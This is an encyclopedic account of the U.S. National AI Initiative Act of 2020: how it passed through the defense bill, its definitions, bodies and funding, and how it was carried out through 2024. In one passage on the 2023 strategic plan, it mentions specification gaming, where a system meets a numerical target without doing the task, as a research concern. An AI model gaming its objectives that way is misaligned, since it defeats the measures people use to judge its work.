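# The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and the National AI Initiative Office

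## How Congress came to legislate on federal AI research, 2016–2021

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 ("the Act") is a United States statute that sets up a federal programme of research, education and standards work on artificial intelligence, called the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative ("the Initiative"). A small White House office, the National AI Initiative Office, coordinates the Initiative. The Act became law on 1 January 2021 as Division E of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021.

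*National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), the U.S. Code chapter that holds most of the Act's text, gives the President and federal agencies duties concerning grants, plans, budgets and reports. The Act also ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, to produce voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. The Act does not regulate companies, and a firm that takes no federal money does not have to follow any of it.

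The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 is important because much federal work now depends on it. The U.S. Code's *Artificial intelligence* section, a later statute, requires NIST's director to carry out the activities that the Act authorized. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives also began their draft bill on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's unit for testing AI systems, by amending the Act's definitions.

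### The machinery of federal research

The United States has no ministry of science, and Congress sets each research agency's budget separately. The National Science Foundation (NSF) makes grants to universities, the Department of Energy runs national laboratories and their supercomputers, NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, and the Department of Defense funds its own research. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), the bill (H.R. 6216) from which most of the Act comes, gives an idea of how far AI had spread through this system by 2020. It lists eighteen agencies and offices, from NASA to the Treasury, that would need a seat on a coordinating committee.

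The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which also advises the President on science, is responsible for coordinating these agencies. It works largely through the National Science and Technology Council, a body of agency heads and senior White House officials whose committees write joint plans. Neither OSTP nor the council can move money between agencies' budgets. Their powers are mostly limited to convening people, circulating plans and pressing agencies while the President's budget is being prepared.

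The Act authorizes spending but does not provide the money. An authorization is a law that permits spending up to a stated sum. Congress must also pass an appropriation to provide the money, and it can appropriate less than the authorized sum or nothing at all. The legal blog Inside Global Tech, in its summary of the new law, mistakenly wrote that Congress had "appropriated" $400 million to NIST, when the Act only authorized that sum.

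The annual defense authorization act does not provide budget authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act*. It attracts sponsors of other bills because Congress passes it every year, while most bills never get a vote. The act for fiscal year 2021 was the sixtieth consecutive one, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Conference Report Summary for the Fiscal Year 2021 National Defense Authorization Act*. A member who can attach an unrelated bill to it has a good chance of seeing that bill become law within months.

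### Coordination without a statute, 2016–2019

Federal coordination on AI began without Congress. In October 2016, the Obama administration's National Science and Technology Council published a strategic plan for AI research, which set priorities for the agencies that fund it. The Trump White House added a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to coordinate federal AI work at a senior level, and updated the research plan in 2019.

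President Trump's Executive Order 13859, of February 2019, launched the American AI Initiative. The White House later described five lines of effort under it: more research investment, access to federal data and computing, technical standards, workforce training and work with allies. The order also led to a yearly tally of what agencies spend on AI research. The White House called its strategy the "first ever" national one, which is accurate only if the 2016 plan is not counted as a national strategy.

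In November 2019 the council published a progress report on AI research since 2016 (Edwards, *White House Issues Progress Report on Federal Investments to Push AI R&D*, 2019). The work had survived a change of president and party and was not about to collapse without a law, but it had survived because the new administration wanted it to.

Each of these measures had a gap that only Congress could fill:

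- The research plans set priorities, but nobody had a legal duty to update them, to measure progress against them or to pay for them.
- The Select Committee existed at the White House's pleasure. A later president could dissolve it, or simply stop calling meetings.
- An executive order binds agencies only within the law and the money they already have. Trump could tell agencies to give AI priority in their existing budgets, but could not authorize new spending, and any successor could revoke the order.

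Congress, by contrast, had itself created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, through the defense act for fiscal year 2019, according to a note by the lobbying firm Lewis-Burke. The commission's role was only advisory, so it could recommend changes in the law but depended on members of Congress to take them up.

### Two bills

The Act has two main predecessors. The first was S. 1558, the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*, which Martin Heinrich (D-New Mexico) introduced on 21 May 2019 with Rob Portman (R-Ohio) and Brian Schatz (D-Hawaii). It was the first bill from the Senate's new AI caucus, and Defense Daily presented it as an effort to match China's push in the field. The senators criticized the existing arrangements mildly, writing that several interagency committees were already working on related tasks and that the reporting structure "could be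 simplified".

The bill proposed a coordinating office under OSTP, a single interagency committee, a panel of outside advisers, and research programmes at NIST, NSF and the Department of Energy. It would have authorized $2.2 billion over five years: $40 million a year for NIST, $300 million a year for Energy, and $20 million a year for each of up to five NSF research centres. One of the centres was to focus on bringing AI into schools, and one was to be at a minority-serving institution.

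H.R. 6216 followed on 12 March 2020, sponsored by the chair of the House Science Committee, Texas Democrat Eddie Bernice Johnson, and its senior Republican, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma. It kept the structure of the Senate bill but nearly tripled the funding, to about $6.3 billion over five years, including $4.8 billion for NSF.

The House sponsors also described the problems more bluntly. Their bill opened with nine findings, among them that the government "lacks clear understanding of the capabilities of artificial intelligence". Other findings were that researchers outside the best-equipped companies had too little access to data and computing power, that academia and industry lacked good benchmarks for testing AI systems, and that federal grants were poorly suited to large interdisciplinary projects. In the House Science Committee (2020) announcement, Lucas emphasized competition, warning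 that without a national strategy "the U.S. will lose our narrow global advantage". Johnson spoke of leadership too, along with ethics, safety and fairness.

Quite different organizations endorsed the bill. The House Science Committee's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* page lists IBM, the Computing Research Association and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It probably helped that the bill required almost nothing of anyone outside government.

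| | S. 1558 (May 2019) | H.R. 6216 (March 2020) | The Act (January 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the outside advisers | Director of NSF | Secretary of Energy | Secretary of Commerce |
| First strategic plan due | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Ethics statements from grant applicants | No requirement | Compulsory at NSF and Energy within 18 months | Both agencies report to Congress on options |
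| Authorized sums over five years | $2.2 billion | $6.3 billion | Close to H.R. 6216 |
| End of the Initiative | No date | No date | 1 January 2031 |

### What changed in the final text

The final law kept most of H.R. 6216, including its definition of artificial intelligence and the exact sums for NSF and the Department of Energy. It omitted the bill's findings, and several of the changes altered what the law could do.

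Congress weakened the ethics provision the most. H.R. 6216 would have made every applicant for an AI research grant from NSF or the Department of Energy describe the work's foreseeable risks to society, and reviewers would have weighed the answer before making an award. The Act only requires the two agencies to report to Congress on options for such a rule, after the National Academies, which advise the government on science, finish a study of how to govern computing research.

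The enacted law gave defense and intelligence agencies a larger role than the House bill had. The House sponsors had excluded the Department of Defense from their definition of an agency head, and one of their four purposes was to "maximize the benefits of artificial intelligence systems for all American people". In the U.S. Code, that purpose has been replaced by the coordination of research among civilian agencies, the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. New clauses also bar the Initiative from directing intelligence work or changing how information is classified. Presumably these changes were among the concessions made to include the legislation in a defense bill.

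Congress also gave the outside advisers more to do and ordered a subcommittee on law enforcement, whose subjects include facial recognition. It added civil rights and disability rights organisations to the groups the advisers should come from. H.R. 6216 had already dropped the senators' rule that industry could fill no more than half the seats.

The Act extended oversight to more congressional committees than H.R. 6216 would have, but it required less information to be reported to them. Under H.R. 6216, the interagency committee would have reported every year to two congressional committees, with an assessment of how well agencies were carrying out the strategic plan. Under the Act, the report goes to fifteen committees and need contain only a budget summary and a description of the research institutes that agencies have set up.

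Other members' bills also contributed provisions. Senators Gardner, Peters and Wicker had proposed a national AI programme at NIST (announcement archived by Vote Smart, 2020). According to Inside Global Tech, their bill was one of the sources of the NIST provisions. Two other bills called for a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers, whereas H.R. 6216 had called only for a study of the country's computing needs.

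### Through the defense bill

Neither source bill got out of committee under its own number, according to LegiScan's pages for S. 1558 (*Bill Sponsors*) and H.R. 6216 (*National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*). In an early attempt to get around this, Heinrich recast the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* in 2019 as an amendment to the defense bill for fiscal year 2020, but the attempt did not succeed that year.

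The House tried the same route in the summer of 2020, and this time it worked. On 1 July, when the House Armed Services Committee met to amend its defense bill, Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, offered an amendment that drew on H.R. 6216. The committee's papers (House Armed Services Committee, 2020) list it as item 394, with a one-line description, in a package of more than fifty amendments from a single subcommittee's area. The package also included a briefing on supercavitating ammunition, another on vaccines for botulism and plague, and two sets of recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI. The committee's bill also included the research resource task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Armed Services Committee Proposes $740.5B NDAA to Establish National Cloud*.

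The full House passed the bill on 21 July, after a late floor addition of an AI centre at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the federal weather and ocean agency, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson Applauds Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence Initiative in NDAA* (2020). Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed on a common text, the conference report. The House took it up on 8 December, according to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 6395* (2020), and passed it the same day. In a statement quoted by the House Science Committee, Johnson and Lucas thanked the Senate Commerce Committee and the Armed Services Committees for their part in the legislation. The Senate agreed to the report 84–13 on 11 December, and Congress sent the bill to the President that day, according to the legislative history of the *William M. (Mac) Thornberry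 National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021*.

President Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI. Among other things, he wanted Congress to repeal the legal protection that websites have for what their users post, and he objected to renaming military bases that honoured Confederate officers. Overriding a veto requires the votes of two thirds of the members voting in each chamber. The House voted to override on 28 December 2020 by 322 to 87, and the Senate on 1 January 2021 by 81 to 13, as Inside Global Tech reported. The notes in the U.S. Code give 1 January as the date of the law's approval because the Senate voted that day; Trump never signed the law.

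Trump's administration showed no objection to the AI provisions. Later in January it opened the Initiative Office, and the White House presented the Act as codifying the President's own policies by making the Select Committee permanent and requiring updates to the research plan. Those parts did codify his policies, but the coordinating office, the outside advisers and the five-year authorizations had all been in Heinrich's bill of May 2019.

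## What the Act orders, and of whom

Division E has five titles. The first creates the Initiative and the bodies that coordinate it, and the other four assign work to NSF, the Department of Commerce and the Department of Energy. Nearly every duty falls on a federal official, who is required to act where the Act uses "shall" but can choose whether to act where it uses "may".

### The definition of artificial intelligence

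The Act defines AI, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), as a machine-based system that works towards "human-defined objectives" and can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under the definition, such systems take inputs from machines and people, use them to perceive an environment, and "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner". They then use "model inference" to "formulate options for information or action".

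A chatbot fits this definition fairly easily. Its developer sets the objectives, and training software builds a model from a large body of text without anyone writing the rules by hand. The chatbot then runs that model on a user's question to produce an answer. "Perceive" is a slightly odd word for taking in typed text, but a conversation on a screen is plausibly a virtual environment.

A calculator that works out income tax from fixed rules is a harder case. It arguably meets the first sentence of the Act's definition of AI, since people set its objective and its result could count as a decision if a tax office acts on it. It fails the second sentence, because a programmer copied the rates and thresholds from the tax code and the software forms no model from its inputs. This assumes that the second sentence sets conditions, although it is worded as a description. That stricter reading is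 probably right, because otherwise the second sentence would add nothing and much ordinary software would count as AI.

A system can count as AI under the Act without learning. The Act defines machine learning separately, as an application of AI in which systems "automatically learn and improve on the basis of data or experience". A warehouse robot that uses hand-written methods to map a room from sensor data and plan a route would qualify.

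Federal law also contains an older definition of AI, in section 238(g) of the defense act for fiscal year 2019. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* identifies five formulations in it, which together could cover nearly any intelligent system. Presidents of both parties have since preferred the Act's version. Biden copied it into Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and Trump's January 2025 order, reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, adopts it by section number. The definition matters less in the Act itself, because no company gains or loses a right by falling under it. It mainly affects which projects agencies fund and report as AI.

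### The Initiative and its office

The Act requires the President to establish the Initiative and gives it four purposes:

- to keep the United States in the lead in AI research and development;
- to lead the world in developing and using trustworthy AI, in government and in business;
- to prepare present and future workers for AI across the economy;
- to coordinate AI research among the civilian agencies, the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

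"Trustworthy" has no definition in the Act. Congress left it to NIST to work out what the word involves.

The President must also carry out eight kinds of activity, such as supporting research through grants and access to computing, funding AI education from primary school upwards, and cooperating with "strategic allies". These categories are so broad that almost any existing AI grant would fall into one of them. The President decides which agency heads take part. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 94 current government-wide AI requirements. This list of activities was the only requirement it found that applied to the Executive Office of the President as a whole rather than to individual White House offices.

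The Initiative Office is the body that is supposed to keep the work moving. The director of OSTP must "establish or designate" it and appoint its director, with no deadline and no vote in the Senate. The office has four duties:

- It gives technical and administrative support to the Interagency Committee and the outside advisers.
- It is the point of contact on federal AI work for agencies, companies, universities, state governments and others.
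- It conducts regular public outreach, including to civil rights and disability rights organisations.
- It promotes access across the government to the technologies and expertise that come out of the Initiative.

None of these duties includes a power to compel anyone. The office cannot approve or block an agency's budget, and it cannot demand information from a private firm. The Act does not authorize any money for it either. It must have "sufficient staff", who may include people on loan from other agencies, and each year OSTP's director must send Congress an estimate of the office's costs with a summary of what each agency will contribute. The office therefore depends on the goodwill of the agencies it coordinates. (The clause on costs refers to an "Initiative Coordination Office", a name that appears nowhere else in the Act and is probably left over from an earlier draft.)

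### The Interagency Committee

The Act's Interagency Committee, made up of federal agencies, coordinates the Initiative through the National Science and Technology Council. OSTP's director is one co-chair. The other seat rotates every year among Commerce, NSF and Energy, and OSTP's director chooses which of them is next. The Act drops H.R. 6216's list of members. An agency joins only if its head and OSTP's director agree, so a reluctant agency can apparently stay out.

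The Act allowed OSTP to designate an existing body instead of creating a new one, and the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence took on the role.

The committee's largest task is a strategic plan for AI. The first was due by 1 January 2023, and the committee must update it at least every three years. The plan has to contain goals, priorities and metrics covering seven subjects:

- the areas of research that need federal leadership;
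- long-term funding for interdisciplinary work;
- research on ethics, safety, security, bias and other effects on society;
- data sets for researchers;
- computing facilities;
- education and training;
- the network of research institutes.

The metrics matter because the earlier research plans did not require anyone to measure progress. The Act does not specify what should happen if an agency scores badly on them.

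Each year the committee must also propose a coordinated budget for the Initiative to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the President's budget. OMB is free to ignore the proposal. Within 90 days of the President's budget request, the committee must also send Congress a report that breaks down spending by Commerce, Defense, Energy, Agriculture, Health and Human Services, and NSF, so Congress can compare the main agencies.

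### The outside advisers

The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) draws its members from universities, companies, nonprofits and federal laboratories. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* section requires the Secretary of Commerce to set up the committee and appoint its members, after first consulting six other officials, including the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The Act does not fix the committee's size, but NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) allows 9 to 35 members, who are unpaid and usually serve three years.

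NAIAC advises the President and the Initiative Office on thirteen subjects. Six concern the Initiative's own performance:

- progress measured against the Interagency Committee's metrics;
- whether the Initiative needs updating;
- the balance of funding across it;
- whether the strategic plan is helping to maintain American leadership;
- how well the Initiative is managed;
- whether it deals adequately with ethical, legal, safety and security issues.

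The other seven are wider:

- American competitiveness in AI;
- the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence";
- the workforce, including people whom the technology displaces;
- uses of AI in government operations, such as health care and disaster recovery;
- cooperation with allies;
- accountability and legal rights;
- benefits for different regions of the country.

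The second of these contains the Act's only mention of artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI able to match people across most intellectual tasks. In 2020 it was unusual for a statute to call for regular advice to the President on such systems, though Congress did not define the term or order any preparation for the technology.

The Act required the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) to send its first report to the President and ten congressional committees by 1 January 2022, and to send them further reports at least every three years.

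NAIAC's chair must also set up a subcommittee on law enforcement. Under the Act, the subcommittee advises the President on bias (including whether police use of facial recognition needs more oversight), data security, ways for the government to adopt AI while limiting abuse, and legal standards for privacy, civil rights and disability rights. The charter, however, requires the full committee to debate and agree to any recommendation before it goes to the President. Members from industry or the federal laboratories can therefore soften advice on policing that the subcommittee wanted to send.

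The Act exempts NAIAC from section 14 of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the general law on outside advisers to the government. Under that section, as it now appears in the U.S. Code's *Fiscal and administrative provisions*, an advisory committee ends two years after its creation unless the President or the responsible official renews it or, if Congress created it, another law sets its duration. Committees that Congress created must also file a new charter every two years and cannot act until they do.

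Because of the exemption, NAIAC stays in existence even if an administration does not renew it. Its charter, which the Commerce Department filed on 13 September 2024, describes the committee's duration as "continuing", although the charter itself runs out after four years unless the department renews it. But members serve at the Secretary's discretion, and the Act sets no minimum number of members and no deadline for filling a vacancy. A Secretary who did not want the committee's advice could therefore leave the seats empty, and the committee would still legally exist.

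### A task force to plan shared computing

Congress also ordered the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force to consider whether the NAIRR was feasible and advisable, and to draw up a roadmap for it. The NAIRR would be a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers and students.

The task force had twelve seats, four each for the Interagency Committee, universities and private organisations. The directors of OSTP and NSF, or people they designated, were co-chairs and held two of the committee's seats. They had 120 days, until 1 May 2021, to choose the other members.

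The roadmap had to cover who would own and run the system, what computing and data it needed, how to control access, how to protect privacy and civil rights, and how to pay for it, including through partnerships with companies. An interim report was due twelve months after the last appointment and a final one six months later. The task force would dissolve within 90 days of the final report. The Act does not order anyone to build the system or authorize money for it, so the plan would need either a second decision by Congress or an agency willing to start from its existing budget.

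### Work for the agencies

NSF must run a programme to support a network of AI research institutes, and any other agency may fund institutes too. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* section sets awards at five years, renewable for five more at a time after a merit review. An institute works either on one sector, such as farming or health, or on a problem common to all AI, such as trustworthiness. A sector institute must include some work on ethics, safety and security in its field. Every institute needs both public and private partners, and all the money has to stay in the United States. The programme is "subject to the availability of funds", and the Act sets neither a number of institutes nor a sum for them, as the American Institute of Physics pointed out.

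**NIST.** Section 5301 adds a section on AI to NIST's founding statute, at 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, outside the chapter that holds most of the Act. NIST must support technical standards for trustworthy AI, including ones for detecting bias in training data, and must take part in the organisations that write them. Its best-known task is to produce voluntary guidance, due by 1 January 2023, which became the AI Risk Management Framework. The guidance must include methods for developing trustworthy systems, assessing them and reducing their risks, along with common definitions for terms such as explainability, robustness and fairness. It must not require anyone to use a particular product.

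Two smaller tasks were due a year earlier: guidance on how companies, laboratories and agencies could share data voluntarily, and best practices for documenting where training data came from, why it was collected, what uses are permitted, and which populations it leaves out.

Much of what people now call AI safety testing is optional for NIST. Under the U.S. Code, NIST's director "may" support research on verification, control, resistance to attack, and benchmarks for safety, and "may" produce data sets. A law of August 2022 added testbeds as another option. The mandatory duties in the same section do not require NIST to test any AI systems.

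**NSF.** Besides funding AI research, NSF must pay for AI education at every level and set up several new programs. One helps universities recruit AI faculty by paying up to three years' salary for each new hire. It is open to minority-serving institutions, universities with high but not the highest research activity, and those in states that receive little NSF money. Another gives social scientists, ethicists and lawyers up to a year's salary to develop research on technology ethics. A five-year pilot, with AI as its first topic, was to test short applications and internal review for fast-moving subjects, where NSF's usual process can be slow.

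The **Department of Energy**'s programme covers AI for large simulations, specialised computer hardware, analysis of scientific data, and trustworthy AI. For trustworthy AI, the Secretary must fund projects on "safety and robustness, including assurance, verification, validation, security, and control". Similar wording appears in NIST's list, which is optional. The Act does not specify how much Energy must spend on these projects. The department must also open its supercomputers to AI research and upgrade them where necessary. It is the only agency that the Act requires to review its own risk policies and, where necessary, issue new ones consistent with NIST's framework.

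The **National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA)** must set up an AI centre to coordinate the agency's projects, train its staff and prepare its weather and ocean data for use in AI. The agency may withhold models or data on national security grounds.

The Act gave NSF 90 days, until 1 April 2021, to hire the National Academies to study how AI affects jobs across the economy, what new work it creates and what data would help to track the changes. The report was due by 1 January 2023. This order is in section 5105, which is missing from the Code chapter but has the same legal force as the rest of the Act. The Act's full text, including this section, is in AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), part of an online archive of AI laws.

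No official or agency faces a penalty for missing any of these deadlines. Congress can complain, hold a hearing or cut a budget, but it could do all of that without the Act.

### The money

The Act authorizes about $6.35 billion over five fiscal years, and about three quarters of it is for NSF.

| Fiscal year | NSF ($m) | Energy ($m) | NIST ($m) | NOAA ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
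| 2021 | 868.00 | 200.00 | 64.00 | 10.00 | 1,142.00 |
| 2022 | 911.40 | 214.00 | 70.40 | – | 1,195.80 |
| 2023 | 956.97 | 228.98 | 77.44 | – | 1,263.39 |
| 2024 | 1,004.82 | 245.00 | 85.18 | – | 1,335.00 |
| 2025 | 1,055.06 | 262.16 | 93.70 | – | 1,410.92 |
| **Total** | **4,796.25** | **1,150.14** | **390.72** | **10.00** | **6,347.11** |

The amounts rise each year by 5% for NSF, 7% for Energy and 10% for NIST. NIST's share grows fastest but is still only about 6% of the total, which is small for the agency with the most specific deadlines.

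Adding up every figure in the Code chapter gives the wrong total. The chapter leaves out NIST's money and includes $102 million in authorizations for a programme on veterans' health (15 U.S.C. 9462), which comes from a different law, the Energy Act of 2020.

The $868 million the Act authorized for NSF in 2021 was double what the agency had spent on AI in 2019, but according to AIP it matched what NSF had already requested, so the increase was already under way. The authorizations end after fiscal year 2025. Congress can still appropriate money for AI research after that, but the Act sets no targets for those years.

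### Where the Act stops

The Initiative ends on 1 January 2031, ten years after the Act became law. The sunset clause mentions only the Initiative and does not repeal the rest of the Act. The Initiative Office, the Interagency Committee and NAIAC would then have little left to do, because the Act defines nearly all their duties by reference to the Initiative. NIST's mandate should continue, because it is in a separate statute with no end date. The research programmes at NSF and the Department of Energy have no end date either.

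The Initiative may not affect "sources and methods", meaning the people and techniques that intelligence agencies use to collect information, and the Director of National Intelligence decides what would affect them. The Act also leaves every official's authority over intelligence unchanged. These limits, along with the bars on directing intelligence work and reclassifying information, are hard to reconcile with the Initiative's fourth purpose, which is to make sure that civilian, military and intelligence research on AI inform one another. In practice, the intelligence agencies can decide how much they share.

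## Putting the Act into practice, 2021–2024

OSTP opened the Initiative Office on 12 January 2021, eleven days after the Act became law and eight days before President Trump left office. The rest of the Act took longer to carry out. By the end of 2024, agencies and advisers had produced most of the main documents Congress ordered, nearly all of them late.

| What the Act ordered | Due | Done |
|---|---|---|
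| Initiative Office | No deadline | 12 January 2021 |
| Appointment of the NAIRR Task Force | 1 May 2021 | June 2021 |
| NAIAC's first report | 1 January 2022 | May 2023 |
| NAIRR interim report | June 2022 | May 2022 |
| NAIRR final report | December 2022 | January 2023 |
| AI Risk Management Framework | 1 January 2023 | 26 January 2023 |
| AI strategic plan | 1 January 2023 | 23 May 2023 |
| National Academies' study of AI and jobs | 1 January 2023 | November 2024 |

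### The Initiative Office

In its launch statement, the White House put the office in charge of "overseeing and implementing" the national AI strategy and called it the "central hub" for federal AI research and policymaking. This role was larger than the support, liaison and outreach duties listed in the Act, but the statement did not mention any new powers. FedScoop's *National AI Initiative Office launched by White House* reported that Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, predicted the office would be integral to federal AI work "for many years to come".

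The founding director was Lynne Parker, a computer scientist on loan from the University of Tennessee. She was also deputy US chief technology officer and OSTP's assistant director for AI, according to *Lynne Parker*, a profile on the OECD's AI website. Parker had helped lead the 2016 research plan under Obama and stayed on under Biden, which gave the new office some continuity. She left in 2022, according to Axios' *Trump names picks for key science and AI posts* (2024).

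After that the leadership changed often. The National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022) lists Arati Prabhakar, who was also running OSTP, as the Initiative Office's director in November 2022. Mark Latonero became deputy director in February 2023 (Cooper, 2023, *OSTP Names Mark Latonero National AI Initiative Office Deputy Director*). By October 2023 the director was Wade Shen, and by November 2024 it was Karen Kornbluh. The office therefore had at least four directors in under four years, and the first three held other OSTP posts at the same time.

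OSTP does not appear to have published a headcount or a budget for the office. The best clue to its size is a staff list from OSTP (2023), which names more than 130 people. Only two of them, Shen and Latonero, have titles that mention the Initiative Office. The office probably had somewhat more staff than that, because agencies lent it people and some of its staff had general titles. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, for example, was a "senior policy advisor".

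Her work gives the clearest picture of what the office did day to day. According to NSF, deBlanc-Knowles co-chaired the NAIRR Task Force, oversaw the writing of the 2023 strategic plan and led the first national strategy on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let researchers analyse data without exposing personal details. The office also supported the Select Committee and ran AI.gov, where it posted public comments on the strategic plan. Most of this work falls under the duties set out in the Act. The launch statement also mentioned "policymaking", but there is less evidence of that in the office's record.

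### The strategic plan

Parker expected the new strategic plan by the end of 2022, according to Federal News Network. NITRD, the long-running federal programme that coordinates computing research, gives its release date as 23 May 2023, nearly five months after the deadline. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) names 27 writers, ten of them from NIST. It has nine strategies:

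1. long-term investment in fundamental and responsible AI research;
2. better methods for people and AI to work together;
3. ethical, legal and social effects;
4. safety and security;
5. shared data sets and computing for training and testing;
6. standards, benchmarks and other means of evaluation;
7. the research workforce;
8. partnerships with companies and universities;
9. international cooperation.

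The first eight came from the earlier plans, which the council judged to be still broadly valid. Only the ninth was new.

The chapter on safety begins with the practical problem of deciding how much testing is enough before deploying a system whose behaviour varies or that nobody can fully explain. The council called for testing methods that can keep up with larger models and ways to check systems made of many interacting AI parts. It also wanted more work on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software behaves as specified, and on red teaming, in which trusted testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

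The same chapter covers "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" and specification gaming, in which a system learns to meet a numerical target without doing the task the target was supposed to measure. The council wrote that such risks were hard to quantify and needed more research. It was unusual for a federal research plan to include them. The chapter gives no budget, deadline or lead agency for the work.

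The sixth strategy deals with evaluation, including technical standards, benchmarks, testbeds and the auditing of systems already in use. It relies heavily on NIST.

The Act also requires metrics, and the plan does contain some, on a single page near the end. The council called them "proposed metrics":

- investment in AI research;
- investment in education and training, including the number of scholarships and fellowships;
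- the number of programmes that several agencies share, including those with outside partners;
- investment in a NAIRR, the number and diversity of its users, and the number of its data sets;
- the number of federally supported testbeds in a public inventory.

This probably meets the Act's literal requirements, but the metrics are weak. Nearly all of them count money, programmes or users, and none has a target or a starting figure. An agency that doubled its spending on safety research could score well even if the research produced nothing useful. No metric deals specifically with safety, ethics or international cooperation, which are three of the nine strategies. The NAIRR metrics could not measure anything in May 2023, because the NAIRR did not yet exist.

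The council planned to use the metrics in progress reports every three years. When agencies published a report covering 2020 to 2024, spending was again the main result reported in Executive Gov's *New Report Shows Increasing Investments by Federal Government Entities in Artificial Intelligence*.

### Spending against the authorized sums

The annual budget reports, which the Act required by June in these years, were also late. The report for fiscal year 2023 is dated 28 November 2022, the next came out on 16 November 2023 (NITRD, 2023), and the third followed in November 2024. All three appeared after the fiscal year they covered had begun. The delay did less harm than it could have because Congress had not yet passed its final spending laws for those years.

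The reporting agencies together spent $2.91 billion on AI research in 2022 and $3.12 billion in 2023, according to NITRD's tables. Congress provided $2.98 billion for 2024, and President Biden requested $3.32 billion for 2025. These totals are much larger than the sums in the Act, mainly because they include agencies for which the Act authorizes no funding. The National Institutes of Health alone spent $1.07 billion in 2023, more than NSF.

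A fairer test is to compare the three main agencies that the Act does fund. The figures below, in millions of dollars, compare the authorizations with the amounts in the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024). They exclude supplemental funding, and the Energy figures include the department's nuclear security agency.

| Agency | 2023 authorized | 2023 actual | 2024 authorized | 2024 enacted | 2025 authorized | 2025 requested |
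|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 957.0 | 773.0 | 1,004.8 | 602.6 | 1,055.1 | 690.5 |
| Energy | 229.0 | 212.5 | 245.0 | 211.3 | 262.2 | 359.5 |
| NIST | 77.4 | 35.0 | 85.2 | 51.7 | 93.7 | 94.8 |

NSF received about $586 million less than its authorized amount over 2023 and 2024. NIST, which had to write the risk framework, got less than half of its authorized amount in 2023. Congress was only partly responsible for these shortfalls. Biden's 2025 request for NSF was about a third below the authorized level, although his requests for the Department of Energy and NIST were above it.

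The comparison is rough because agencies decide for themselves which projects count as AI research, and their categories do not match the Act's. Enacted figures can also rise later. The government-wide total for 2023 rose from $2.95 billion when first enacted to $3.12 billion in the final accounts. Even so, a revision of that size would be far too small to close NSF's gap.

### The research institutes

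NSF had announced the first seven AI research institutes in 2020, so the Act gave a legal basis to a programme that already existed. By the time Parker left, the institutes accounted for $360 million in investments and covered 40 states, according to Federal News Network. Their partners included the Department of Agriculture, Google, Amazon and Intel. There were 25 institutes by May 2023 and 27 by the end of 2024.

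At least two of the National AI Research Institutes work directly on trustworthy AI. One, led by the University of Oklahoma, studies it in weather and ocean forecasting. The other, led by the University of Maryland since 2023, studies how people affected by AI systems can take part in designing and governing them.

Annual spending on the institutes rose from $77.9 million in 2022 to $118.5 million in 2023, then fell to $69 million in the enacted budget for 2024, according to NITRD. Most of the fall came from the Department of Agriculture, whose contribution dropped from $40 million to $8 million.

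### NIST's risk framework

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, less than four weeks late. It is voluntary because the Act ordered it to be, and because NIST has no general power to regulate companies. The framework sorts the work of managing risk into four functions. A hospital that wants software to predict which patients will develop sepsis, for example, might use them as follows:

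- **Govern:** The hospital decides who is responsible for the software and who can order staff to stop using it.
- **Map:** It works out where the software will be used, which patients it will affect, and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** It tests how often the software misses cases or raises false alarms, and whether the errors are worse for some groups of patients.
- **Manage:** It uses the results to decide whether to buy the software, restrict it or reject it, and keeps checking after the purchase.

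NIST also had to define "trustworthy". It listed seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, which should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST acknowledged that these can conflict. It set no minimum level for any of them and left each organisation to choose how much risk to accept. The framework can therefore be used in almost any industry, but two hospitals could follow it carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

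### The plan for shared computing

The NAIRR Task Force published its final plan in January 2023 and estimated that the system would cost $2.6 billion over six years. About $2.25 billion of this would pay for computing, data and other resources, and most of the rest for running the system.

The task force proposed a single portal through which researchers could reach a mixture of university and government supercomputers, commercial cloud services, data sets and testbeds. One agency, which the task force suggested should be NSF, would manage the funding, and a steering committee from several agencies would set the direction. An independent organisation outside government would handle daily operations. Parker defended the NAIRR by arguing, much as the House sponsors had in 2020, that too few researchers had access to large-scale computing and data.

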